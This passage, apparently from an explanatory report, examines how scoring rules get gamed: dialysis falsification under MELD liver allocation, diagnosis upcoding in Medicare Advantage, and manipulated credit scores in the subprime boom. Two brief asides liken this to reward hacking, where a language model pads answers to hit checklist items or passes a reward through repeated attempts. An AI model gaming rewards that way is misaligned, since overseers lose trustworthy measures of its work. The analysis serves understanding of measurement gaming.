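The original rule also gave too many points to patients who really were on dialysis. De Ferrante and colleagues found that dialysis was associated with about the same risk of death as a creatinine of 2.4. The original formula would give 8.4 points for that creatinine level, but it gave dialysis patients 13.3. So the formula overvalued the same input that German doctors falsified. A lower cap reduces both the excess points for real dialysis patients and the points gained by falsification, though even the smallest gain in the table would still move a patient past many others.

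More recently, *MELD 3.i* (Tanaka, Lai and colleagues, 2025) proposes updating the weights regularly. Each update starts from the weights of MELD 3.0 and adjusts them using recent data, more where the new evidence is strong and less where it is weak. Using data on 13,764 adults who joined the US list between July 2023 and June 2024, the team fitted the first update, MELD 3.1, to the first two thirds by listing date and tested it on the rest. The c-statistic rose from 0.7152 to 0.7195. A net 3.1 percent of the patients who died or dropped out moved into a higher band, and women accounted for the entire net gain.

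The starting figure of 0.7152 is more striking than the improvement, because the same MELD 3.0 formula had scored 0.869 on patients from 2016 to 2018, also for 90-day outcomes. A fall that large in about six years would be faster than the one the Baylor group reported, which suggests that differences in method explain at least part of it. New weights would not reverse any part of the fall that comes from those differences.

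Regular updates handle drift well but are a poor remedy for gaming. If some centers report dialysis that never took place, those patients will die less often than real dialysis patients, and the next update will give dialysis fewer points. This reduces the benefit of false reporting, but it also takes points away from people whose kidneys have failed. Updates also rely on data from a waiting list where the current score has already determined who gets a transplant, so each new version must correct for the deaths that transplants prevented.

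## Diagnosis-based risk scores in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member to cover that member's care. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, reports in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that 55 percent of eligible people belonged to a private plan in 2025. It projects that these plans will receive $615 billion in 2026.

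If CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, paid insurers the same amount for every member, they would profit from healthy members and lose money on sick ones. CMS therefore multiplies a base payment by each member's *risk score*, a prediction of what that person would cost in traditional Medicare. Unlike MELD, which relies mostly on laboratory values, the risk score relies on diagnoses that the insurers themselves submit, and every diagnosis on CMS's list raises the payment.

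### What a diagnosis is worth

Each member's score is the sum of points for age, sex, a few other personal facts and every recorded condition on a published list. CMS sets the points by regression on spending in traditional Medicare, so each condition's value reflects the average extra cost associated with it there. The average person in traditional Medicare scores 1. If a disease has several grades, such as the stages of kidney failure, only the most severe one recorded counts. Diagnoses from one year determine the payment for the next. Brown, Duggan and colleagues point out in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* that a condition earns the same points whether it appears on one claim or a hundred in a year.

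*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, calculates the 2026 payment for a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His plan receives $12,000 a year for an average member.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 |
| Extra for having both conditions | 0.112 |
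| **Total** | **1.034** |
| Morbid obesity, if the plan adds it | 0.186 |
| **New total** | **1.220** |

(KFF's text gives 0.336 for heart failure, but its total requires 0.360.) CMS divides the total by 1.067, to keep the average score at 1 in later years, and then takes off 5.9 percent because private plans record more diagnoses:

payment = $12,000 × (1.034 ÷ 1.067) × 0.941 = $10,943.

Adding morbid obesity to one man's recorded diagnoses raises the annual payment for him by almost $2,000, or 18 percent, to $12,911.

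The diagnosis may well be true. In traditional Medicare, most payments depend on the procedure, so a doctor who treats the man's heart failure has little reason to also record his weight. CMS fits the points to these sparser records. An insurer that records everything therefore receives more than its members would have cost in traditional Medicare, even if every code is correct. MedPAC adds that gaps in the traditional records also inflate the points, because the regression attributes the cost of unrecorded conditions to whatever is recorded.

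### Finding more diagnoses

*Coding intensity* is how fully a plan or doctor records a patient's conditions. *Upcoding* usually means raising coding intensity to increase payment, although people use the word for anything from thorough record-keeping to fraud.

Insurers have two main tools for adding diagnoses. One is the health risk assessment, a questionnaire that can put a condition on file even if nobody treats it that year. KFF found that insurers often reward members for completing one. The other is the chart review, in which an insurer searches medical records, sometimes with AI, for conditions that the doctor did not report. Chart reviews raised the payment for one member in six, and KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers* puts the extra payments at about $24 billion in 2023. The score gives no points for leaving a condition out, so insurers have a financial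 incentive only to add conditions. A checklist that rewards a language model for each item its answer includes creates a similar incentive.

CMS requires a diagnosis to come from a hospital or a visit with a clinician, and the patient's record has to support it. But CMS has audited few plans. In September 2026, federal auditors reported that one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan had frequently exaggerated their members' health needs. The resulting overpayments came to almost $180 million over two years, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

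### Separating coding from patient mix

High scores in a private plan don't prove upcoding, because the plan may have sicker members. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2015) separates the two explanations by looking at whole counties. Suppose a tenth of a county's Medicare population switches from traditional Medicare to private plans. If the people who switch are unusually healthy or sick, the average score in each group changes, but the county average doesn't, because the same people still live there. The county average rises only if people get higher scores after they switch.

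Private enrollment grew quickly from 2006, and Geruso and Layton used the large differences in growth between counties. They could also check the timing of any effect from a plan's coding. It should appear with a delay, because the payment rules base a new member's first score on diagnoses from the year before.

For every 10 percentage points of growth in private enrollment, a county's average score rose by 0.64 points on a scale where 100 is average. This implies that the plans' coding raised scores by about 6.4 percent in the first year of membership and 8.7 percent by the second. A real change in health of that size is hard to believe, because 39 percent of people in the market would have to become diabetic to raise the county's scores by 6.4 percent.

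A second test followed people in Massachusetts as they turned 65 and moved from commercial insurance to Medicare. Those who later chose private Medicare plans and those who chose traditional Medicare had a stable gap in recorded diagnoses for years beforehand. The gap jumped once they entered Medicare, by an amount that agreed with the county estimates.

The effect was largest, at 16 percent, in plans owned by the doctors and hospitals that provide the care, nearly three times the effect in other plans. Insurers want more diagnoses, but doctors record them, and an insurer that doesn't employ the doctors has to persuade or pay them to record more. Common ownership removes most of that obstacle, so these plans can raise their risk scores more under the same published formula.

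Geruso and Layton estimate that, without any deduction, coding would have cost the government about $10.2 billion a year, or $650 per member. Their data end around 2010, and the practice has grown since. MedPAC cites a later study that found a gap of 10.1 percent in 2016 and 17.4 percent in 2021, and another that found 18.6 percent in 2021.

### One deduction for every plan

CMS began deducting a percentage from all private plans' scores in 2010. The deduction started at 3.4 percent and reached 5.9 percent, the legal minimum, in 2018. CMS may deduct more but never has.

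Suppose two plans of equal size have members who would all score 1.0 in traditional Medicare. Plan A records diagnoses as doctors in traditional Medicare do, while plan B's coding raises scores by 20 percent. After the deduction, A's members score 0.94 and B's score 1.13, so the government underpays A by 6 percent and overpays B by 13 percent. A deduction of 9.1 percent would make the average correct, but A's members would then score 0.91 and B's 1.09. As in other cases of unequal gaming, subtracting the average does not remove the difference between plans, and B receives 20 percent more than A for comparable members at any uniform deduction.

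Medicare Advantage plans differ widely in how much their coding raises risk scores. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) estimates that coding inflated scores by 8.4 percent on average in 2014, and by between 1.1 and 22.2 percent among the 20 largest contracts. According to MedPAC, 16 percent of members in 2024 were in plans whose coding raised scores by less than the deduction Medicare applies to offset it, while eight organizations coded more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) estimates that differential coding brought insurers $33 billion in extra revenue in 2021, with 42 percent going to UnitedHealth.

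Plans can spend extra revenue on dental care, lower charges and other benefits that attract members, so a plan that records fewer diagnoses loses members as well as revenue. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage overpayments persist despite new efforts curb costs*, MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran describes "irresistible incentives to play the game". The deduction weakens the incentive only slightly, lowering the value of the obesity diagnosis in KFF's example from $2,092 to $1,968.

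MedPAC would prefer to remove the sources of the difference first, for example by ignoring diagnoses from health risk assessments, and might then apply larger deductions to plans that code more. Refitting the points can reduce the reward for false reports under MELD but not in Medicare Advantage, because CMS fits them only to data from traditional Medicare, which exclude the private plans' codes.

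### Whether a more detailed score is safer

Before 2004, the score depended almost entirely on facts such as age, sex and disability, which explained about 1 percent of the variation in people's spending. Private plans attracted people who cost less than these facts predicted. In 2004 CMS began to phase in a new formula with seventy disease categories, which explained 11 percent. A more detailed score should make it harder for insurers to profit by choosing their members.

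Brown and colleagues argue that it can leave them more. Their example has three types of people in equal numbers. The amounts are in arbitrary units, and the last two columns show what the government pays beyond each person's cost.

| Type | Cost | Payment before | Payment after | Excess before | Excess after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 8 | 9.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
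| Cancer, in chemotherapy | 13 | 8 | 9.5 | −5 | −3.5 |

In the example, the plan receives the average payment of 8 for every member before the change, so it tries to enroll healthy people. Afterwards the payment depends on whether a person has cancer, so the plan tries to enroll cancer patients in remission. They are harder to find, so attracting one costs the plan 2, compared with 1 for a healthy person. The plan still makes a profit of 1.5 on each. Its members now have higher scores, as CMS intended, but the government's excess payment per member rises from 3 to 3.5.

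The argument depends on costs varying more among sick people than among healthy ones. A plan cannot be overpaid by more than about $3,500 for someone with a score of 0.5, because costs can't fall below zero. If it could avoid the most expensive tenth of people with a score of 5, the average overpayment for the rest would be over $9,000. Plans have to accept every applicant, but they choose their doctors, extra benefits and advertising. They also have room to predict spending better than the formula does, since earlier research suggests that insurers can predict at least 20 to 25 percent of the variation.

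Survey data on Medicare patients fit this account. Relative to people who stayed in traditional Medicare, those who joined private plans after 2003 had higher scores than earlier joiners, but lower costs for their score. Brown and colleagues estimate that overpayments rose by about 9 percent of average Medicare spending per person. Their main conclusion is more cautious. They find no evidence of a net reduction in overpayments. CMS also raised payments across the board to ease the transition, which makes the size of the increase in overpayments harder to interpret.

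Other research from that period, however, suggested that the new formula had largely solved the problem, as Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues (2026) note in *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*. MedPAC later estimated that selection raised payments by 9 to 11 percent in every year from 2015 to 2023, which supports Brown and colleagues, at least on whether the problem persisted.

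This kind of selection leaves each person's score unchanged. The plan looks for people whose scores are already too high, so it exploits errors in the formula, and auditing the diagnoses would not reveal it. The detail CMS added to the formula made its predictions more accurate, but it also made upcoding possible. An insurer can't change a member's age, but it can add a diagnosis by paying for a chart review, so the new features were much cheaper to manipulate.

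### Removing the easiest codes

CMS proposed its next large revision, known as V28, in February 2023 and phased it in from 2024 to 2026. Healthcare Economist's *Risk Adjustment and Incentives for Upcoding in Medicare* (2024) counts 115 condition categories in V28, compared with seventy in 2004, so V28 is not a simpler formula. The revision changed which diagnoses earn points. CMS dropped about 2,000 codes that it considered especially easy to inflate, according to Adler, Feyman and Ippolito's *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (2026). CMS also gave some related categories the same weight, so changing "diabetes" to "diabetes with complications", for example, no longer earns extra points.

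In MedPAC's example for 2022, a vascular disease diagnosis raised the payment for an 80-year-old man by $3,620, compared with $1,284 for diabetes without complications. Vascular disease was also among the conditions that chart reviews most often added. V28 sharply narrowed the vascular disease category.

In *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, MedPAC analyst Andy Johnson scored the same 2024 members under the old formula, V24, and the new one, V28. Private plans' scores were 18 percent above those of similar people in traditional Medicare under V24 and 9 percent above under V28. Organizations that had coded 20 to 25 percent above traditional Medicare lost 11.5 points on average, compared with about 5 points for those at 5 to 15 percent. V28 therefore narrowed the differences between plans, which a uniform deduction cannot do. However, organizations at 0 to 5 percent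 lost 7.9 points, more than those at 5 to 15 percent.

CMS could make these targeted cuts because the formula is transparent, but much of the problem remains in the codes it kept. Among the ten conditions that contributed most to the gap under the old formula, the codes that V28 dropped account for 30 percent of the difference in coding. The other 70 percent comes from codes that still count, mainly for diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity. These conditions are serious and do predict spending, so dropping them would weaken the formula's predictions more.

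Johnson's comparison is also weak evidence of how insurers will respond. The 2024 scores used diagnoses from 2023, the year CMS proposed the new formula, so insurers had hardly any time to adapt.

### How much overpayment is left

For 2026, MedPAC projects that coding will put the scores of people in private plans about 10 percent above those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The deduction reduces this gap to about 4 percent (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04), and the remaining gap costs the government $22 billion. Selection adds about 11 percent, or $57 billion. Without either effect, private plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare. Altogether, MedPAC expects the government to pay $76 billion, or 14 percent, more than it would for the same people in traditional Medicare.

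These projections can change a lot in a year. In 2025, MedPAC projected that year's coding gap, before the deduction, at 16.4 percent. In 2026, it lowered the figure to 12.5 percent. Correa and Patil explain in *The Game(ing) isn't Over* that the earlier projection started from 2023 data, when the old formula was still in use, while the newer one could use data from 2024, the first year of V28. The 2024 data also showed scores growing more slowly than MedPAC had assumed. The 10 percent figure for 2026 is also projected from 2024 data and could need a similar correction.

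MedPAC estimates the coding gap by comparing people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status. It attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. The estimate is too high if private plans' members are really sicker than others of the same age and sex, and too low if they are healthier.

In a paper published in January 2026, Albanese and three other CMS officials reported a much lower figure. They applied V28 to 2022 data and found that a coding difference of only 1.5 to 2 percentage points would have remained after the deduction. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites this result to argue that coding intensity is "in reality much smaller than MedPAC represents", and contrasts it with MedPAC's earlier figure of 10 percent.

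That comparison mixes two formulas, as the dates show.

| Source | Year of the data or projection | Formula | Gap after the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPAC | 2022 | V24, then in force | about 10% |
| CMS officials | 2022 | V28, applied in retrospect | 1.5–2% |
| MedPAC | 2026 | V28, now in force | about 4% |

The first two rows differ mainly because V28 gives fewer points for the same records. The difference between the last two could come from four more years of coding growth, which is why KFF considers the two estimates consistent. Growth of only about half a percentage point a year would be enough. Adler and colleagues note that the officials' calculation assumes insurers do not change their behavior, so it probably overstates what V28 achieves. The Congressional Budget Office also estimates about 4 percent after the deduction, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal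 Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026).

The insurers have a better case on selection, which makes up most of the $76 billion. Nobody can observe what a private plan's member would have cost in traditional Medicare. MedPAC compares the spending of people before they switched to private plans with that of people who stayed in traditional Medicare, then extends the result to members who never switched or lack enough earlier data. Switchers are only about a third of members. Bozzi and colleagues, who work for Humana, instead used private plans' records of care, priced at traditional Medicare's rates, to compare switchers with other members directly. They found that selection raised payments by 4.9 to 5.8 percent in 2020 to 2022. Their attempt to reproduce MedPAC's method gave 8.2 to 8.8 percent.

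Bozzi and colleagues replace an assumption with data, but the data come from after people joined Medicare Advantage. A plan that manages care tightly or submits incomplete records will seem to have cheaper members, and they acknowledge that they can't fully remove such effects. If the same proportional reduction applied to 2026, MedPAC's total would fall from $76 billion to roughly $55 billion, which is still a large overpayment.

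Other objections concern what the total means. Buck cites a report by another industry group complaining that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's overpayment estimate for 2024, although the program had not changed. This is a fair warning about how much the figure depends on the model. The Better Medicare Alliance (2026) also objects that MedPAC ignores the extra benefits that members receive. Those benefits matter to whether the spending is worthwhile, but they do not make the risk scores more accurate. *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended the estimates at an event held by the same group.

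### Coding after V28

MedPAC also put the remaining overpayment from coding at 4 percent in 2018 and 2019, when the 5.9 percent deduction first took full effect. By 2022 the overpayment had reached about 10 percent. Correa and Patil expect insurers to adapt again, and report that companies already sell training, coding manuals and AI tools designed for V28.

For 2027, CMS will also ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that are not linked to a visit with a clinician, which it expects to cut payments by about 1.5 percent. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, written while the rule was still a proposal, calculates from CMS's projections that the coding gap would shrink by 2.4 percentage points in 2027, less than the full gap MedPAC estimates for 2026. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments*, CMS postponed an update of the formula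 itself to give insurers more time to adjust to V28.

Insurers can get around the chart review rule by linking their reviews to visits, because linked diagnoses will still count. In 2022, only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added had no link to a visit. KFF warns that the savings will be smaller than CMS expects if insurers put more effort into linking the others.

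## Credit scores and the subprime mortgage boom

A US credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on a debt. Most mortgage lenders use the FICO score, which Fair Isaac developed and the three national credit bureaus calculate from their records. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) explains that the score predicts trouble within the next two years, from one missed payment to bankruptcy. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk.

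Fair Isaac publishes approximate weights for what goes into the score. Payment history counts for about 35 percent, the amounts owed for 30 percent, the length of the credit history for 15 percent, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10 percent each. The company keeps the formula secret, including how many points each item is worth. Borrowers therefore know that they should pay on time and stay well below their credit limits, but not exactly how much doing so will raise their scores.

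The credit score leaves out income and savings. Mortgage lenders also look at the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. A borrower with a ratio of 95 has put down only 5 percent, so a small fall in house prices leaves them owing more than the home is worth.

During the boom in subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with recent credit trouble, forecasts that relied on these two numbers became very inaccurate. Lenders had changed how they used all the information the scores left out. Few borrowers seem to have faked their scores.

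### Loans made for sale

Subprime lenders increasingly sold their loans through securitization, in which a bank pools thousands of mortgages and sells investors the right to the payments. The share of new subprime loans that were securitized rose from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006. Investors based the price they paid for a loan on the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio and a few other recorded facts. They could not see what a loan officer might learn in an interview, for example that the applicant's job was about to end or that the appraiser had inflated the value of the house. Economists call this *soft information* because an outsider can't verify it.

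Selling loans discourages lenders from collecting information about borrowers beyond what is on paper. Suppose that one in 20 applicants who look alike on paper will default, at a cost of $50,000 to whoever owns the loan, and that an interview that identifies the bad risks costs $500 per applicant. A lender that keeps every loan avoids an average of $2,500 in losses per applicant by interviewing. If it sells 30 percent of its loans, it avoids $1,750, which still justifies the interview. If it sells 85 percent, it avoids only $375, which is less than the interview costs, so it does better to stop interviewing.

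Rajan and colleagues model this idea formally and add that investors need not be fooled. Investors who expect careless lending will pay less for every loan with a given score and ratio. But the lower price does not restore the incentive to lend carefully, because a careful lender receives the same price as a careless one. Contracts gave little protection either, since buyers could typically return a loan only if it defaulted within three months.

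The study tests this with about 2.9 million home-purchase loans issued between 1997 and 2006, from a database covering more than 90 percent of securitized subprime loans. If lenders used soft information, two borrowers with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio would often pay different interest rates. This was the case in 1997, when the score and the ratio together explained only 3 percent of the variation in interest rates. That share rose to 14 percent in 2000, 32 percent in 2003 and 50 percent in 2006. An extra ten points on the loan-to-value ratio was associated with an interest rate 0.3 percentage points higher in 1997 and 1.15 points higher in 2006.

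Part of this rise might come from better credit records on subprime borrowers, which would give lenders a good reason to rely on the score more. But better records should have made default forecasts more accurate, and the forecasts got worse. Cheaper funding might also explain the rise, since it lets lenders accept riskier borrowers. That should have widened the range of interest rates among people with the same score, but the range narrowed, and it did so most below a score of 600, where a loan officer's judgment should matter most.

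*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the published version of the study, adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased. The rate had once reflected some of the lender's own judgment about the borrower, but by the end of the boom it mostly repeated information already in the score and the ratio.

### How far the forecasts fell short

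Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35 percent of subprime loans. The model used the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and whether the borrower had documented income and assets. They applied the model to later loans without changing its weights, counting defaults within two years. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the average errors the paper reports.

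| Loans issued in | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Share of defaults the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

The data end in May 2008, before some of the 2006 loans were two years old, so the last row probably understates the problem.

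The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments. Among the 2006 loans, the error was about 8 percentage points larger when the score was 70 points lower, and about 2 points larger when the loan-to-value ratio was ten points higher. The model also became worse at telling borrowers apart. The pseudo-R², a standard measure of fit, was 7 percent on the loans used to build the model. When the researchers used the model's predictions to explain actual defaults, it was about 3 percent for 2001 loans and 1 percent for 2006 loans. Adding a constant to every prediction would have corrected the average but would not have made the model better at telling borrowers apart.

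As a check, they repeated the exercise within the early period, using loans with little documentation. A model fitted to earlier loans missed the default rate of 1999 and 2000 loans by about one percentage point out of 11 to 12, an error that could be due to chance. So default models did not always fail when applied to a new year.

However, the table probably exaggerates how much lending standards fell between 2001 and 2004. The model predicts lower risk for loans with lower interest rates, without adjusting for the general level of rates. Average US mortgage rates fell by about two percentage points between 2000 and 2004. At the model's weight for fully documented loans, a drop of that size lowers the same borrower's predicted risk from 12 percent to about 8 percent. Some of the fall in the predicted column is therefore probably due to the general drop in rates.

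Rating agencies used similar models to decide how much protection investors in the safest bonds needed. If the agencies had anticipated the errors, they would have required more protection for the pools where the errors turned out largest. Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between protection and errors in the pools from 2005 and 2006. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent.

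### The cut-off at 620

Many lenders treated a score of 620 as a dividing line. Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Seru and Vig compared low-documentation loans on either side of it. A borrower at 621 should be slightly less risky than one at 619, but loans just above the line defaulted roughly 10 to 25 percent more often than those just below. Loans above the line were also easier to sell, and Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had screened less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

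Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman replied in 2014 that the 620 cut-off had a different origin. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy many US mortgages, had advised lenders to look more closely at applicants below 620. Lenders then used the cut-off to decide how carefully to check an application, whether or not they meant to sell the loan. Bubb and Kaufman found that defaults jumped at 620 even in groups of loans where the share sold did not. If they are right, the cut-off is poor evidence that securitization caused careless lending.

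In both accounts, lenders checked applicants just below the line more carefully than those just above it. This reversed the score's ranking among the people who received loans, so that a borrower with a score of 621 was a worse risk than one with 619. The score had not changed, and borrowers did not need to do anything to cause the reversal. A lender can reduce the problem by checking all applicants near the line equally carefully.

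### Income that nobody checked

Low-documentation loans, which people in the business called liar's loans, made the lack of information worse because borrowers could state an income without proving it. Their share of the subprime loans in Rajan and colleagues' data grew from about 25 percent in 1997 to 44 percent in 2006.

*Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) examines all 721,767 loans that one large national bank made between January 2004 and February 2008. The bank specialized in low-documentation loans, which made up 70 percent of the total, and sold more than 85 percent of its loans. Low-documentation borrowers looked as good in the bank's records as other borrowers, but the share who fell behind on their payments was 5 to 11 percentage points higher, depending on whether the bank or an outside firm had arranged the loan. The information the bank had on file explained almost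 none of this difference.

In these records, among borrowers who had to prove their income, those with higher incomes fell behind less often. Among low-documentation borrowers, those who reported higher incomes missed more payments, especially when an independent broker had arranged the loan. Dawes's case for simple weights depends on each feature's relationship with the outcome keeping the same direction. Here the direction reversed when lenders didn't verify income, so a rule that gave points for income would have favored the low-documentation borrowers who were more likely to miss payments.

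To estimate how much borrowers exaggerated their incomes, Jiang and colleagues used the fully documented loans to fit a model that predicted income from the borrower's credit score, age, sex and race, along with neighborhood income and unemployment. They then applied the model to low-documentation borrowers. These borrowers reported incomes that were on average 28.7 percent, or $1,830 a month, above the prediction. The median excess was 20 percent.

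The model explains only 7 percent of the variation in income, so it can't identify individual liars. The average also depends on the assumption that low-documentation borrowers earned no more than similar people who supplied documents. The researchers left out the self-employed, for whom that assumption is least plausible. The pattern of missed payments supports their reading. Among borrowers who had proved their income, those who earned more than the model predicted missed slightly fewer payments. But in low-documentation loans from brokers, an increase of one standard deviation in this unexplained income raised the chance of falling behind by 4 percentage points. Most of that effect came through the terms of the loan, mainly its size, because a higher stated income qualified people to borrow more.

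People with lower estimated incomes exaggerated slightly more in percentage terms, which is the more harmful pattern of unequal gaming. The bank paid brokers mainly for the volume of loans they brought in. But firms that had a long-term relationship with the bank, and so a reputation to lose, brought in borrowers who performed almost exactly as their records suggested.

The bank charged very little for the extra risk. Low documentation added 9.4 percentage points to the probability of missed payments, after controlling for other characteristics, but only 0.24 percentage points to the interest rate on a fixed-rate loan, or $46 a month for a median-sized loan. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the bank could not easily see the difference before 2007, when overall delinquency was still low, and had less reason to look because it sold most of the loans.

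### Careless lending or a changing economy

The default forecasts might also have failed because house prices fell and unemployment rose. This would be drift, which doesn't require bad incentives. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020), a working paper from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), makes the strongest case for it. Kiefer and Mayock used mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016, including prime loans and loans that lenders kept. They fitted a model to each year's loans and tested it on loans from all the other years.

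A model fitted to 2006 loans predicted 37 percent too few defaults among 2007 home-purchase loans and 52 percent too few among refinancings. A model fitted to 2007 loans predicted 47 and 113 percent too many, respectively, for 2006 loans. The prediction failures continued after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. Its share of new mortgages fell from about 42 percent in 2006 to 2 percent in 2019.

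Kiefer and Mayock argue that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios are only proxies for the events that make people default, mainly losing income and the home's value falling below the debt. The loan-to-value ratio hardly matters when house prices rise everywhere, because even a borrower with no down payment soon has some equity, but it matters a great deal when prices fall. A model fitted in one of these periods therefore has the wrong weights for the other, even if borrowers respond to hardship the same way in both.

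Their own figures suggest that the credit score held up better than this account implies. Among 2007 purchase loans, borrowers with scores above 800 were 36 percentage points less likely to default than those with scores of 550 or below, other things being equal. Among 2016 loans the gap was only 4.8 points, but defaults had become much rarer overall. As a multiple of the average default rate, the gap fell only from 3.1 to 2.7. For the loan-to-value ratio, the gap between loans above 99 percent and those of 60 percent or less fell from 1.5 times the average default rate to 0.5. So the score lost calibration but apparently kept much of its power to rank borrowers, while the ratio lost some of both.

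To separate the effect of the economy from that of the lenders, Kiefer and Mayock gave the model the actual later changes in house prices, interest rates and unemployment, which no lender had at the time. The shortfall for 2007 loans dropped from 37 to 12 percent for purchases and from 52 to 32 percent for refinancings. The economy explains much of the error in those years, but a substantial part remains unexplained.

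Rajan and colleagues did something similar with house prices alone, refitting their model each year. Refitting cut the average error for 2006 loans from 25.5 percentage points to 15.1, and adding future house prices cut it to 6.1. For 2005 loans, the error fell from 14.7 to 8.3 and then to 4.9. Even the refitted model had an unrealistic advantage, because it used the two-year results of 2005 loans, which nobody could have known in 2006. Adding future house prices made little difference for loans issued between 2001 and 2004, since prices were rising.

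Comparing loans by documentation gives better evidence about the lenders. Low-documentation and fully documented loans were concentrated in mostly the same postal areas, so local house prices and unemployment should have affected both. The table shows how far predicted defaults fell below actual defaults on average, in percentage points, when Rajan and colleagues refitted a separate model for each group every year.

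| Loans issued in | Low documentation | Full documentation |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 2002 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 2005 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| 2006 | 20.1 | 9.8 |

For 2001 and 2002 loans, the forecast errors did not differ meaningfully between low-documentation loans and other loans. The recession of 2001 and the rise in unemployment that followed explain those errors about as well as careless lending does. The 2003 and 2004 loans are more informative, because house prices kept rising for the next two years and unemployment was falling. Defaults still exceeded the forecasts, and by more where lenders had checked less. The gap widened for 2005 and 2006 loans, but by then falling prices may have hit low-documentation borrowers harder. When Rajan and colleagues accounted for house prices, the errors for those two years shrank in both groups but remained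 larger for low-documentation loans.

The later forecast failures in the FDIC paper differ from the earlier ones. A model fitted to 2009 loans overpredicted defaults among 2015 purchase loans by 42 percent, even when given the economy's actual path. Careless lending would have made it predict too few. A failed forecast therefore does not prove that incentives were bad. The case against lenders in the boom rests on where the errors appeared, the changes in interest rates, and the inflated incomes.

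Kiefer and Mayock also tried a more complex model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can capture irregular relationships. It usually predicted the number of defaults less accurately than ordinary logistic regression. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the forest counted a loan as a default only if 70 percent of its trees predicted one, a threshold chosen using 2004 loans. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made the logistic model more stable but did little for the forest.

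### Buying and retyping a better score

Borrowers can also raise a credit score without becoming safer. An *authorized user* may spend on another person's credit card without being responsible for the bill, and the account can appear in that user's own credit history. Parents often add their children as authorized users. In the 2000s, companies began selling strangers a place on the accounts of people with long and spotless records. Buying a place was far easier than paying on time for years, and buyers didn't need to know the secret formula.

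In 2007 Fair Isaac announced that its next version, FICO 08, would ignore authorized-user accounts. That would have hurt people with a genuine connection to the account, and US rules require lenders to consider certain accounts that spouses share. The company reversed its decision the following year. It kept the accounts in the score and added an undisclosed method for reducing the benefit of purchased ones. As with dialysis in liver allocation, removing the points for an input that some people falsify also takes them from people who deserve them.

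Purchased credit histories probably did not cause the default models to fail. Rajan and colleagues reasoned that if borrowers had raised their scores temporarily, those scores should drop soon after they got the loan. In a separate set of subprime loans, such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the default models had failed most for borrowers with low scores. Drops were also equally common among loans with and without full documentation. A lender who read the whole credit report could often have spotted the manipulation as well.

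Loan officers can manipulate a score directly by changing its inputs. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl studied a European bank that decided on consumer loans using a score computed only from recorded facts. The bank paid its officers according to how much they lent. When an application failed, officers often changed the inputs and ran the score again until it passed, and they did so most for applicants close to the cut-off. Loans that needed more attempts defaulted more often, so at least some of the changes were not honest corrections.

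Repeated attempts can defeat even a strict threshold. Suppose an unsuitable applicant has a 20 percent chance of passing each time an officer enters slightly different figures, and the attempts are independent. The chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The officer doesn't need to understand the scoring formula, only to see whether the application passed. Training a language model against a reward works similarly, with many more attempts. In the bank's records, the number of attempts predicts default, so a simple remedy is to log every attempt and investigate applications that needed several.

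### Monitoring for drift

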